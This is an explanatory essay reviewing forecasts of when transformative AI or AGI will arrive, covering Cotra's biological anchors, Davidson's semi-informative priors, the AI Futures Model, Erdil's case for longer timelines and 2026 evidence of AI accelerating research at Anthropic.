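Suppose a network runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and needs 10¹⁴ examples. Training takes 10²⁹ FLOP if each example lasts one second, and 10³⁴ FLOP if each lasts a day, or about 10⁵ seconds. A system that must plan months ahead might have to learn from examples that long, which would take far more compute again. Cotra did not know how long the examples would have to be, so she included three ranges.

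Cotra then weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them. According to the AI safety center CeSIA, she gave the three neural network versions 65% in total, including 30% for the middle one. The other anchors shared 25%. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that she reserved the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

Cotra projected the price of computation, the efficiency of training algorithms and the amount a developer would spend on one training run. From these she calculated the first year in which a developer could afford each possible computing requirement. She then weighted those years by the probability of each requirement to get the cumulative probability that a developer could afford the necessary computation by a given year. That probability is 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a review on the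 widely read blog Astral Codex Ten. Cotra rounded her own 50% year to 2050.

Cotra thought her model would overstate the chance of transformative AI over the next few years, because even once a training run is affordable, collecting data, testing the system and satisfying regulators all take time. She thought it would understate the chance over many decades, because researchers might find a completely different route. For dates 10 to 50 years ahead, she was unsure which error would be larger, so she left the model's output unadjusted.

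In 2022, the XPT's superforecasters predicted some of the inputs to Cotra's model. Hadshar reports the results of replacing Cotra's figures with theirs while keeping her estimate of the required computation, which draws on brains and evolution. The chance that someone can afford the training by 2050 falls from about 46% to 20%, and the chance by 2100 falls from 78% to about 61%. The year when the chance reaches 50% moves to the late 2080s, more than 30 years later than in Cotra's forecast.

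The same exercise gives about a 35% chance by 2070, roughly nine times the 3.8% that the median superforecaster gave when asked directly about transformative AI. The direct question defined transformative AI more strictly, which explains part of the gap, but many superforecasters probably also doubted that a developer with enough computation could build it.

### How one input shifts the date

A simplified version of Cotra's calculation fits on one line. If the amount of useful computation grows by a constant factor each year, then

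years to wait = log₁₀(required ÷ available) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

If the requirement is 10³⁵ FLOP and 10²³ were available in 2020, the gap is 12 orders of magnitude. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, puts Cotra's growth factor at 3.6 a year, or 0.556 orders of magnitude. This includes her assumption that better algorithms would make each FLOP 30% more effective every year. At that rate, closing the gap takes 12 ÷ 0.556, or about 22 years. The table changes one input at a time, except in the last row.

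| Assumption | Yearly growth | Required run becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's growth rate | 3.6× | 2042 |
| Requirement 1,000 times larger | 3.6× | 2047 |
| Algorithms improve 68% a year | 4.7× | 2038 |
| Algorithms improve 200% a year | 8.3× | 2033 |
| Algorithms and computation both grow as fast as Epoch AI later measured | 10.7× | 2032 |

Making the requirement a thousand times larger delays the date by only five years, while faster algorithmic progress alone brings it forward by nine. The growth rate matters more because its effect compounds every year. (Cotra's actual 50% year is about a decade later than this sketch gives, partly because she expected spending to stop growing so fast as a single run approached 1% of the largest economy's output.)

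Cotra's estimates of spending and hardware prices were roughly right, but her estimate of algorithmic progress was badly wrong. Her main source for it was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. The last model needed 44 times less computation than the first to reach the same accuracy. The computation required halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra lowered that to about 30%, reasoning that researchers could optimize directly for a narrow test but not for a transformative model that nobody had yet trained.

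Algorithmic progress in leading models has actually been about 200% a year. Astral Codex Ten attributes the error to the choice of task, because image recognition was by then fairly easy, and later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Even if Cotra had used the measured rate without lowering it, the date in the table would have been 2038. She had warned readers about this part of the model, writing, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends."

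Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, extended her model in 2023 to let AI speed up its own development, which moved the 50% year from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox reran Davidson's version with Epoch AI's measurements and got 2030, so better data on growth moved the date more than AI's effect on its own development had.

### Cotra's revision in 2022

Cotra had shortened her own timeline well before these measurements came out. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median estimate moved from 2050 to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) reported in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*.

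She gave several reasons for the ten-year change. AI had improved surprisingly fast, and she had come to think that developers might train a transformative model mostly on short examples, which require far less computation. She had also lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, so some of the change reflects an easier target rather than faster expected progress. As reasons for a later date, she listed possible regulation, the enormous investment needed and the difficulty of turning AI's abilities into economic growth.

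Her revised forecast is concentrated in the 2030s. The probability that transformative AI has arrived rises by 15 percentage points from 2036 to 2040, then by only 10 over the following decade. If it has not arrived by 2040, the same forecast implies only a one-in-five chance that it will by 2050.

### Objections to the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, rejected the method entirely. He saw no reason why an engineered system should need a similar amount of computation to brains or evolution, which use it differently. He also expected researchers to find new approaches that a steady trend in algorithmic efficiency could not represent. Nobody could build a working airplane in 1900, but many people could by 1920, and a chart of engine power would not have explained the change.

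Astral Codex Ten replies that no such break has happened. AI has improved roughly in line with developers' computation and measured efficiency. The main exception came around 2024, when developers began to let models compute for longer before answering, but that change was probably too small to affect a calculation spanning 12 orders of magnitude. This is good evidence for Cotra's assumption that progress would follow computation, but much weaker evidence for the anchors, because nobody can check how much computation is required until someone trains a model that clearly counts as transformative.

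Yudkowsky, who objected to Cotra's forecast, thought AGI would arrive earlier than she estimated, whether the current approach succeeded quickly or researchers replaced it with a better one.

Another common complaint is that the anchors are so far apart. Evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP is 17 orders of magnitude above the lifetime figure, a gap that would take about 30 years to close at Cotra's early growth rate. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out in the middle of the forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, removing every anchor except a brain-sized network trained on examples lasting hours to days barely changes the model's estimates. But the 10% and 90% years still depend heavily on how much weight the extreme anchors get.

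David Roodman reviewed the draft in April 2020 and criticized how Cotra combined the anchors (*Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*). Suppose one method estimates the requirement at 10³⁰ FLOP and another at 10³⁶, each with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Averaging the two distributions, as Cotra did, gives a center of 10³³ and a standard deviation of about 4.2 orders of magnitude. Treating them as independent measurements of one quantity gives the same center but a standard deviation of only 2.1. Cotra's approach seems better here because the anchors are mostly rival theories about what training requires, and several share the same estimate of the brain's speed, so they are far from independent.

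The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the report's elaborate structure hid a simple assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper for decades. Given that assumption, some anchor is bound to come within reach eventually. Astral Codex Ten answers that the model is still useful because it calculates when. Nostalgebraist also made, almost in passing, what turned out to be the most accurate criticism of the report, which was that its forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image classifiers.

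Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research thought the model was overconfident, because Cotra gave growth rates as single values rather than ranges. A range for algorithmic progress would have allowed much faster progress in some simulations. Without one, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely.

Karnofsky gives the most modest defense of the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful, because he wanted rough limits on the date, not a precise year. For that purpose, an error of ten or twenty years matters less. But people who quote the report usually quote its figure of 2050, which has held up worst.

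### Forecasting from failure alone

Two years before he extended Cotra's model, Davidson (2021) asked in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* what someone should believe about AGI timelines if they knew only how long researchers have been trying to build AGI and how often similar projects succeed. His model leaves out computation, brains and what AI can do. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Open Philanthropy's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* dates the start of the field to the Dartmouth workshop of 1956.

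The model treats every year since then as one attempt with the same unknown chance of success. Each failure is a little evidence that the chance is low. If the chance was 1/m in the first year, then after n failed years the chance for the next one is

1 / (m + n)

Davidson's central choice for the first year was 1 in 300. Seventy years have now passed, so the chance for the coming year is 1/370. To get the chance for a longer period, one multiplies together the chances of failing each year. Over the 54 years to 2080 that is

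369/370 × 370/371 × 371/372 × … × 422/423

Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, leaving 369/423 as the chance of continued failure. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − 369/423, or about 13%. The same formula gives a 50% chance of success by 2395, because the chance of continued failure takes 369 years to fall to half.

The forecast depends almost entirely on the first-year chance. Laplace's rule of succession, the textbook choice for someone who knows nothing, sets it at 1/2. In 1956 that would have implied a 98.6% chance of AGI by now. Davidson used history to rule out such values, which is why he called his priors "semi-informative". He compared AGI with several reference classes, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, inventions that transformed work and society, and famous mathematical conjectures.

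These classes suggest different values. Scientific fields have often succeeded at their ambitious projects within decades, but few inventions have changed society as much as the steam engine did. The formula does not determine which group AGI resembles, so the forecaster has to judge. The table shows the chance of AGI by 2080 for four values of the first-year chance and two starting dates, 1956 and 2012, when neural networks began to dominate AI research.

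| First-year chance | Attempts began in 1956 | Attempts began in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 43% | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 24% | 32% |
| 1 in 300 | 13% | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5% |

The starting date makes a large difference only if the first-year chance is high. Someone who began with a chance of 1 in 1,000 already expected a long wait, so 56 more years of failure barely change their estimate. For Davidson's central value, moving the start by more than half a century changes the answer by two percentage points.

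Counting calendar years is questionable because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson also tried versions in which an attempt is a certain amount of research effort or computation. If effort grows by 10% a year, the next seven years or so will contain as much effort as all previous years. If the past contains 70 units of effort and the first unit had a 1 in 300 chance of success, the next 70 units, about seven years' worth, have a 16% chance. That is more than the calendar version gives for 54 years.

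In his abstract, Davidson estimated the probability of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, with other plausible parameter choices giving 1% to 18%. Counting only calendar years would have given about 4%, so allowing for the growth of the field roughly doubled the estimate.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the assumptions in more detail. One reader of the version on the forum LessWrong called the approach useless, arguing that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at AGI, let alone to give it a probability. Indeed, nobody attempted AGI in 1957 and failed in the way a gambler fails to roll a six. The model uses trials to turn years of failure into a probability, and a different method could give a different number.

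A more practical limitation is that the model would give a 1/370 chance of AGI in the coming year whether today's AI could barely play checkers or was one step short of AGI. This is a sensible starting estimate, but forecasters should adjust it once they have looked at current AI, and the model does not show by how much.

### Four models and a synthesis

In 2023 Keith Wynroe and colleagues at Epoch AI reviewed the existing forecasts. They list the year in which each of four models reaches a 50% probability, and those years differ by centuries.

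| Model | 50% year | What it extrapolates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 2052 | Computation a developer can afford | Delays over data, testing and regulation; AI speeding up research |
| Brain emulation | 2064 | Technology for scanning a human brain and simulating it | Every other route to AGI |
| Semi-informative priors | After 2100 | Time or effort spent without success | What AI can already do |
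| Insight-based model | After 3000 | The pace of important discoveries in AI | Growth in computation |

Models built on details of the technology gave earlier dates than models built on general statistics about the past. Judgment-based forecasts mostly agreed with the earlier dates, and Samotsvety's was earlier still. Since forecasters often rely on one another's dates, that agreement only weakly supports Cotra's model.

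Karnofsky, who helped to lead Open Philanthropy, combined several kinds of forecast in 2021. His plain-language summary of Cotra's method calls it the forecast he finds most informative, and describes the target as AI that can automate essentially all the work needed to speed up science and technology. An XPT team listed the figures he used, in a passage that Hadshar quotes:

| | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
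|---|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Biological anchors | Over 10% | Just over 50% | 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own view | Over 10% | About 50% | 67% |

A plain average of the three methods is just under 40% by 2060 and 57% by 2100. Karnofsky's figures are about ten points higher, so he gave Davidson's model much less weight than the other two. His 50% year of about 2060 therefore depends mostly on Cotra's growth rates and on surveys of researchers. New data have since superseded the growth rates, and in 2023 the surveyed researchers moved their date 13 years earlier.

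### Extrapolating what AI can do

The AI Futures Project released its AI Futures Model at the end of December 2025. Like Cotra's model, it projects computation and algorithmic efficiency together, but it uses the measured abilities of AI systems, rather than the brain, to estimate how much is needed.

The original version starts from the coding "time horizon" measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. A time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the longest tasks that a system completes at a given success rate. The modelers guess what horizon would be enough to reach an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its programmers than stop using AI to program. They then project the growth of computation and research staff, allowing for slower growth later.

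In the model, research speeds up as AI takes over more of the coding, which brings the next advance sooner. After the Automated Coder milestone, the main variable is "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Later milestones include a Superhuman AI Researcher and an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's 50% year for that last milestone was 2030. The computer runs the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs and counts how often each milestone has arrived by each year.

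Without the feedback from AI to research, the coding part is easy to calculate by hand. Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks today and an Automated Coder must do tasks that take a working year, or about 2,000 hours. The horizon must then double 11 times, which takes five years if it doubles every five and a half months, or three years and eight months if it doubles every four months. Requiring three working years instead of one adds only about six months at the faster pace.

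AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports changes of this kind. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and the required horizon from three years to one, after newly tested systems continued the fast trend. His 50% year for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

The forecast depends on the shape of the trend as much as its speed. The team argues that the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon. With Kokotajlo's inputs at the end of 2025, replacing that curve with a plain exponential delayed the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that people strongly disagree about the curve and that it is unclear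 whether any finite horizon is enough.

For this reason the August 2026 version adds two other ways of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates an AI company's revenue. The other, which the team prefers, uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. Kokotajlo estimated uplift at 2, guessed that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, and assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. On these assumptions, uplift minus 1 grows from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

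If uplift were 1.2, near the top of what a METR study had measured, the same calculation would give May 2029. A large error in the current uplift estimate therefore shifts the date by only a year, if the doubling time is right. Much of the evidence for the doubling time comes from surveys in which an AI company's staff rate their own productivity, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

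The three methods gave similar dates, but the forecasters did not attach the same certainty to them:

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2027 | 2027 | 2030 |
| Halstead | 2027 | 2029 | 2050 |
| Lifland | 2027 | 2030 | 2070 |

Lifland gives a 10% chance that coding will be automated after October 2070 or never. AI that matches experts at every kind of mental work should come later, so Lifland's distribution for it almost certainly extends past 2100. Much of this caution comes from Lifland's adjustments to the model's results. In December 2025, the model's 90th percentile with Lifland's inputs was 2062, and Lifland moved it to 2085 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.

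Such mistakes have changed forecasts before. When the team replaced the model it had used for *AI 2027*, one version of its 50% year for a similar coding milestone shifted later by five years, mostly because of changes to the model rather than new evidence about AI. The old model had in effect assumed that improving AI software does not get harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. Correcting this and related errors accounted for about two of the five years.

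The model also leaves out some things that could speed up progress, such as AI designing and manufacturing better chips, and it assumes no deliberate slowdown. The team says the step from skill at AI research to skill at all mental work is very rough, so the model's dates for AGI are less reliable than its dates for coding.

A simpler calculation reaches a somewhat later date. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 adjustable inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It does not require fully automated coding or superhuman research taste, yet it gives a 50% chance that more than 99% of AI research will be automated by late 2032 if computation and algorithms keep improving at their current rates. A result that still holds after so much detail is removed is more believable, though both models would fail if growth in computation stalled.

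In its first serious test, the AI Futures Model underestimated how much AI would speed up AI progress. In November 2026, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this estimate implies progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, they had given that less than a 4% chance in even the version of their model with the earliest dates. They now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

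Lifland and colleagues got new dates from the old model by keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those simulations is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These methods agree partly because most of them rely on data from one company. The February 2027 date is less certain than its precision suggests, because the matching simulations are a small and unusual minority of the original ones and Lifland and colleagues could not establish why the rest were wrong.

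## Arguments for and against a date after 2040

The models with the earliest dates depend on AI speeding up its own development. Ege Erdil, who thought in 2023 that AI was 40 years from being able to do nearly all remote jobs, has argued that this feedback is unlikely to become the main driver of AI progress soon. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) expected AI to automate all remote work in about 20 years and gave a 30% chance of it happening within 10.

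### Erdil's case for a long wait

No benchmark tracks how close AI is to doing all remote work, so Erdil used revenue as a measure. He estimated that people around the world earn about $20 trillion a year in jobs they could do from home, and assumed that full automation would correspond to that much revenue. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, would reach that figure in seven or eight years if its revenue kept growing at its recent percentage rate. Erdil expected growth to slow, as it had for internet companies. Their combined revenue doubled about once a year in the 1990s and has doubled at most twice since, after inflation.

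The date depends heavily on how much growth slows. Suppose revenue has to double seven times, and the first doubling takes a year.

| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Years until the seventh doubling |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 30% (Erdil's choice) | 26 |
| 50% (roughly straight-line growth) | 127 |

Erdil wrote that the exact figure of 30% did not matter much, because any allowance for a slowdown would put automation decades away. The table doesn't support that, since a 10% slowdown adds only three years. Revenue also lags behind capability, because an AI system may be able to do a job long before customers pay for it.

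Erdil also doubted that there would soon be enough chips to run so many AI workers. He cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are easy for people are hard for computers. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic but only about a thousand times faster at translation, and in early 2025 they were less than ten times faster at online research. Erdil expected AI's advantage in speed and cost to keep shrinking as it took on work that human brains do well. He therefore assumed that AI workers would at first need at least as much computation as the people they replaced.

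At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-center chips together could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second. If a brain performs 10¹⁵, as Erdil assumed, all human brains together had about 2,000 times the computing power of those chips. If chips keep getting cheaper at the usual pace, $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains in 20 years.

This argument applies better to the automation of the economy than to the arrival of AGI. A company with enough chips to run a few thousand AI workers would have AGI by most definitions, even if the world had far too few chips to replace everyone who works at a computer.

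His remaining argument does bear on AGI itself. Many forecasts of early AGI assume a "software-only singularity", in which automated researchers improve AI software and greatly speed up progress without many more chips. Erdil thought that a researcher's job was about as hard to automate as remote work in general, and that large numbers of automated researchers would soon run short of computing power for experiments and of real-world data. He also thought that many software improvements work only in very large models, so small tests cannot reveal them. He admitted that these arguments were "not very strong", but he still gave only about a 10% chance that, at some point within a decade, software progress would be ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled.

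In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought Erdil and Kokotajlo together for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil now gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. If an explosion would also bring this about, his figures leave about a 30% chance that full automation arrives between 2029 and 2040 and a 50% chance that it arrives later.

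Within about three years, Erdil gave median dates of about 2063, 2045 and 2040. The wording of the forecast changed each time, but full automation sounds, if anything, harder than automating remote jobs. Erdil still has one of the later dates among people who work on this question full time, and he now thinks the true date is as likely to fall before 2040 as after it.

### Scaling, whole jobs and slow adoption

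Many other researchers doubt that today's methods will lead to AGI. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report by its presidential panel on the future of AI research. The panel's survey drew 475 replies, about two-thirds from academics, and 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

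The survey did not ask for a date, and its result doesn't imply one. Someone who thinks AGI needs a new idea might expect that idea in 2028 or in 2090. It is also unclear what counted as a current approach in early 2025, when developers had only recently begun to train models to reason at length before answering. The result is evidence against the view that bigger models alone will be enough, but few people who give early dates now hold that view. Most people who give early dates expect AI to help find whatever is missing.

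Another reason to expect a later date is that AI can score well on tests without doing the job well. In 2025 METR gave an AI agent a small set of real software tasks. The agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a human review. Even Patel (2026), who now gives one of the earliest dates, granted in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and complained that a model able to solve famous mathematical problems can't do the job of a video editor.

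People who expect later dates often point out that new technology spreads slowly. Electricity and the internet each took decades to change daily life. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast it will get there, and a person can accept the direction while doubting the speed. Slow adoption directly delays transformative AI, but not HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it, because their definition depends only on feasibility. Slow adoption could still delay HLMI indirectly if disappointing sales made investors less willing to pay for chips.

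### Faster progress at Anthropic

The 2026 evidence for earlier dates is mostly about AI research, because a feedback loop would begin there. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models had improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before.

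The public part of that estimate comes from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speedup, but thought that other causes had mattered more in late 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the explanation.

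Even a constant speedup would bring AGI much closer if it lasted and applied to everything AGI requires. If the pace of progress doubled, an event 24 years away would be 12 years away, so a forecast of 2050 would become 2038. METR's finding doesn't establish that the speedup will last or apply that broadly. It covers one company and mostly tasks with clear answers, and nobody knows how many points on a benchmark index separate today's models from AGI.

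In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the assessment, worked out what it implies about Anthropic's researchers. Models improve through both more training computation and better software. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four and computation still contributes one, software must contribute three, three times as much as before. Cotra's own range was two to three times.

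Better software in turn takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two count equally, so the speed of software progress rises with the square root of the amount of work:

software speedup = √(labor speedup)

Tripling the speed of software progress therefore takes nine times as much work. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guessed that AI now multiplies researchers' work by about ten. Anthropic's staff put it at about twelve.

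The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but there is less reason to think that people have become better at judging their own speed.

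### Choosing experiments

AI that writes code faster will not speed up research much if people still have to decide what to try. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models on part of this skill. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended problems in AI research, and the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. At least two of the study's 24 human experts attempted each problem, and the study compared the models with only the best human attempt.

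The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as those best attempts, reaching the same score with less than half the computation. Each run cost about a thirtieth as much. The 95% confidence interval for efficiency, from 1.15 to 4.37, is wide because there were only eight problems, but all of it lies above the human level. If that advantage holds in real laboratories, it weakens Erdil's objection, since better experiments would let researchers learn more from a limited supply of chips.

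How fast this skill is growing depends on the measure. Measured by computation saved, the best models have doubled their advantage every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Using their final scores, Sherburn found no change, with a doubling every 14.6 months throughout. The two measures could differ because experts' scores may rise very slowly with more computation. A slightly better score would then count as a very large saving.

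TasteVal gives the model its problem, so it doesn't test whether AI can find a problem worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic that is unrelated despite its similar name, comes closer. Models read 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and chose the better proposal in each pair. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so the ones the experts preferred may not have been the better ones. But the result suggests that models are much further from matching people at choosing a research direction than at working on one they are given.

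### Paid remote work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on work that is closer to a job. Most of its 240 projects come from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. They include animation, architecture, data analysis and game design, and the median project took a person 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good.

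In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Agents submitted corrupted files, eight-second videos instead of eight-minute ones, and drawings of a house that changed shape from one view to the next. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice that of the next-best models in its comparison.

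The rise from one project in 40 to two in five within about 13 months is remarkably fast, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that benchmark progress has little to do with paid work. Some of the rise up to mid-2026 came from better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools, but a client would not care whether the model or its tools had improved.

The index still leaves out much of what people do at work. Each project comes with a complete brief and all the files, so the AI never has to find out what the client wants. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that involves talking to clients, working in a team or handling physical objects, and their projects cover 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance site Upwork. They warn that an agent could score 100% and still do worse than people at the excluded work. LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out the physical work but not the other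 excluded kinds.

### What people close to the laboratories expect

Leaders of AI companies generally give dates well before 2040. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, the *Free Press Journal* reported in October 2026. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, forecasts a less demanding "minimal AGI" that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do. In November 2026 Legg gave it a better than even chance of arriving before 2028, provisionally 65%, according to the news site Digg. Few people could have discovered general relativity, so Legg's system could exist for years before one that passes Hassabis's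 test.

Patel, who is outside the AI companies, only recently came to expect an early date. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) called himself "moderately bearish in the short term". Developers were then teaching models to browse the web and use spreadsheets one skill at a time, and he reasoned that nobody would bother if a system that learned like a person were close. Earlier in 2026, he would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away.

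By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) gives two main reasons. The first is METR's assessment, along with AI companies' figures on their own use of AI. The second is AI's rapid success in mathematics, which Patel takes as a preview of AI research. Both fields offer many problems whose solutions a computer can check, and both reward persistence and the ability to connect ideas from different specialties. He thinks these strengths are more useful in AI research, because a company that finds a better way to train models can use it without understanding why it works.

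One objection is that somebody has to decide what the computer should check. Cindy Wu, replying to Patel online, argued that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. That answer is convincing for the early stage of training, where prediction is the goal, but less so for skills such as managing people, where results come late and there is no agreed way to score them.

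#### Interests and access

People who work at AI companies have reasons to believe in early dates. Their shares are worth more if investors agree with them, and people who expected AGI to take a century would have been less likely to apply for the job. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when METR published its assessment. The company had also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case.

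Anthropic's record is not simply one of exaggeration, however. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research in July. The company had not said so. A company that wants to avoid regulation, or the duties its own safety policy would impose, has a motive to understate how fast it is progressing.

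Outside experts have less money at stake, but they also have less information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see one sudden jump and otherwise the old rate of progress. The unreleased models rule out that interpretation. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026. LEAP's panelists gave their 2050 date in the spring, months before any of this became public.

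People with access also disagree about the date. Erdil now works at Google DeepMind and previously helped to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. He has had both the access and the financial interest that are supposed to produce early dates, yet his median is more than a decade later than Legg's.

### Can automated research outrun its bottlenecks?

In the November debate, Erdil attributed his disagreement with Kokotajlo to the software-only singularity. Cotra's formula shows how the speedup in software progress depends on the relative weights of work and computation. If the two count equally, a hundred times as much work speeds up progress tenfold, even with no extra chips for experiments. If work counts for only a quarter, the same increase speeds it up by a factor of about 3.2. If every new idea needs its own large experiment, extra researchers soon add almost nothing.

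METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted that analysis too, and a year is a short time in a forecast that runs to 2040. A doubling of speed is also compatible with both views, because Erdil denied only that AI's help to researchers would compound through many further doublings on a nearly fixed supply of chips.

Data could also be a bottleneck. Patel and a Princeton student compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement in the first stage of training than better designs did. Most of the gain from data came from filtering text more carefully and generating artificial text, both of which AI researchers can do at a computer. This makes a software-only singularity more plausible where text is concerned, but it is little evidence about skills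 for which useful data barely exists, such as running a long project or repairing a machine.

The next year or two should help test Erdil's case for the 2040s. If Anthropic's researchers get 30 or 100 times as much done as before but the models still improve at only twice the old rate, the bottlenecks he describes will be the most likely explanation. If the rate doubles again without a matching increase in chips, his case will be much weaker.

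### Does AGI include physical work?

Some of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed about research. Patel's 2030 forecast is about expertise, whereas HLMI, as Grace and colleagues define it, also includes physical work such as plumbing and surgery. Someone could expect AI to surpass every human expert by 2030 and still expect HLMI in the 2040s, because robots need factories and their designers have to test them in real time.

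Robots are improving too. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, AI will control them well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. But folding laundry is a single task, and it would be much harder to build a cheap robot that can do everything a plumber does in an unfamiliar house.

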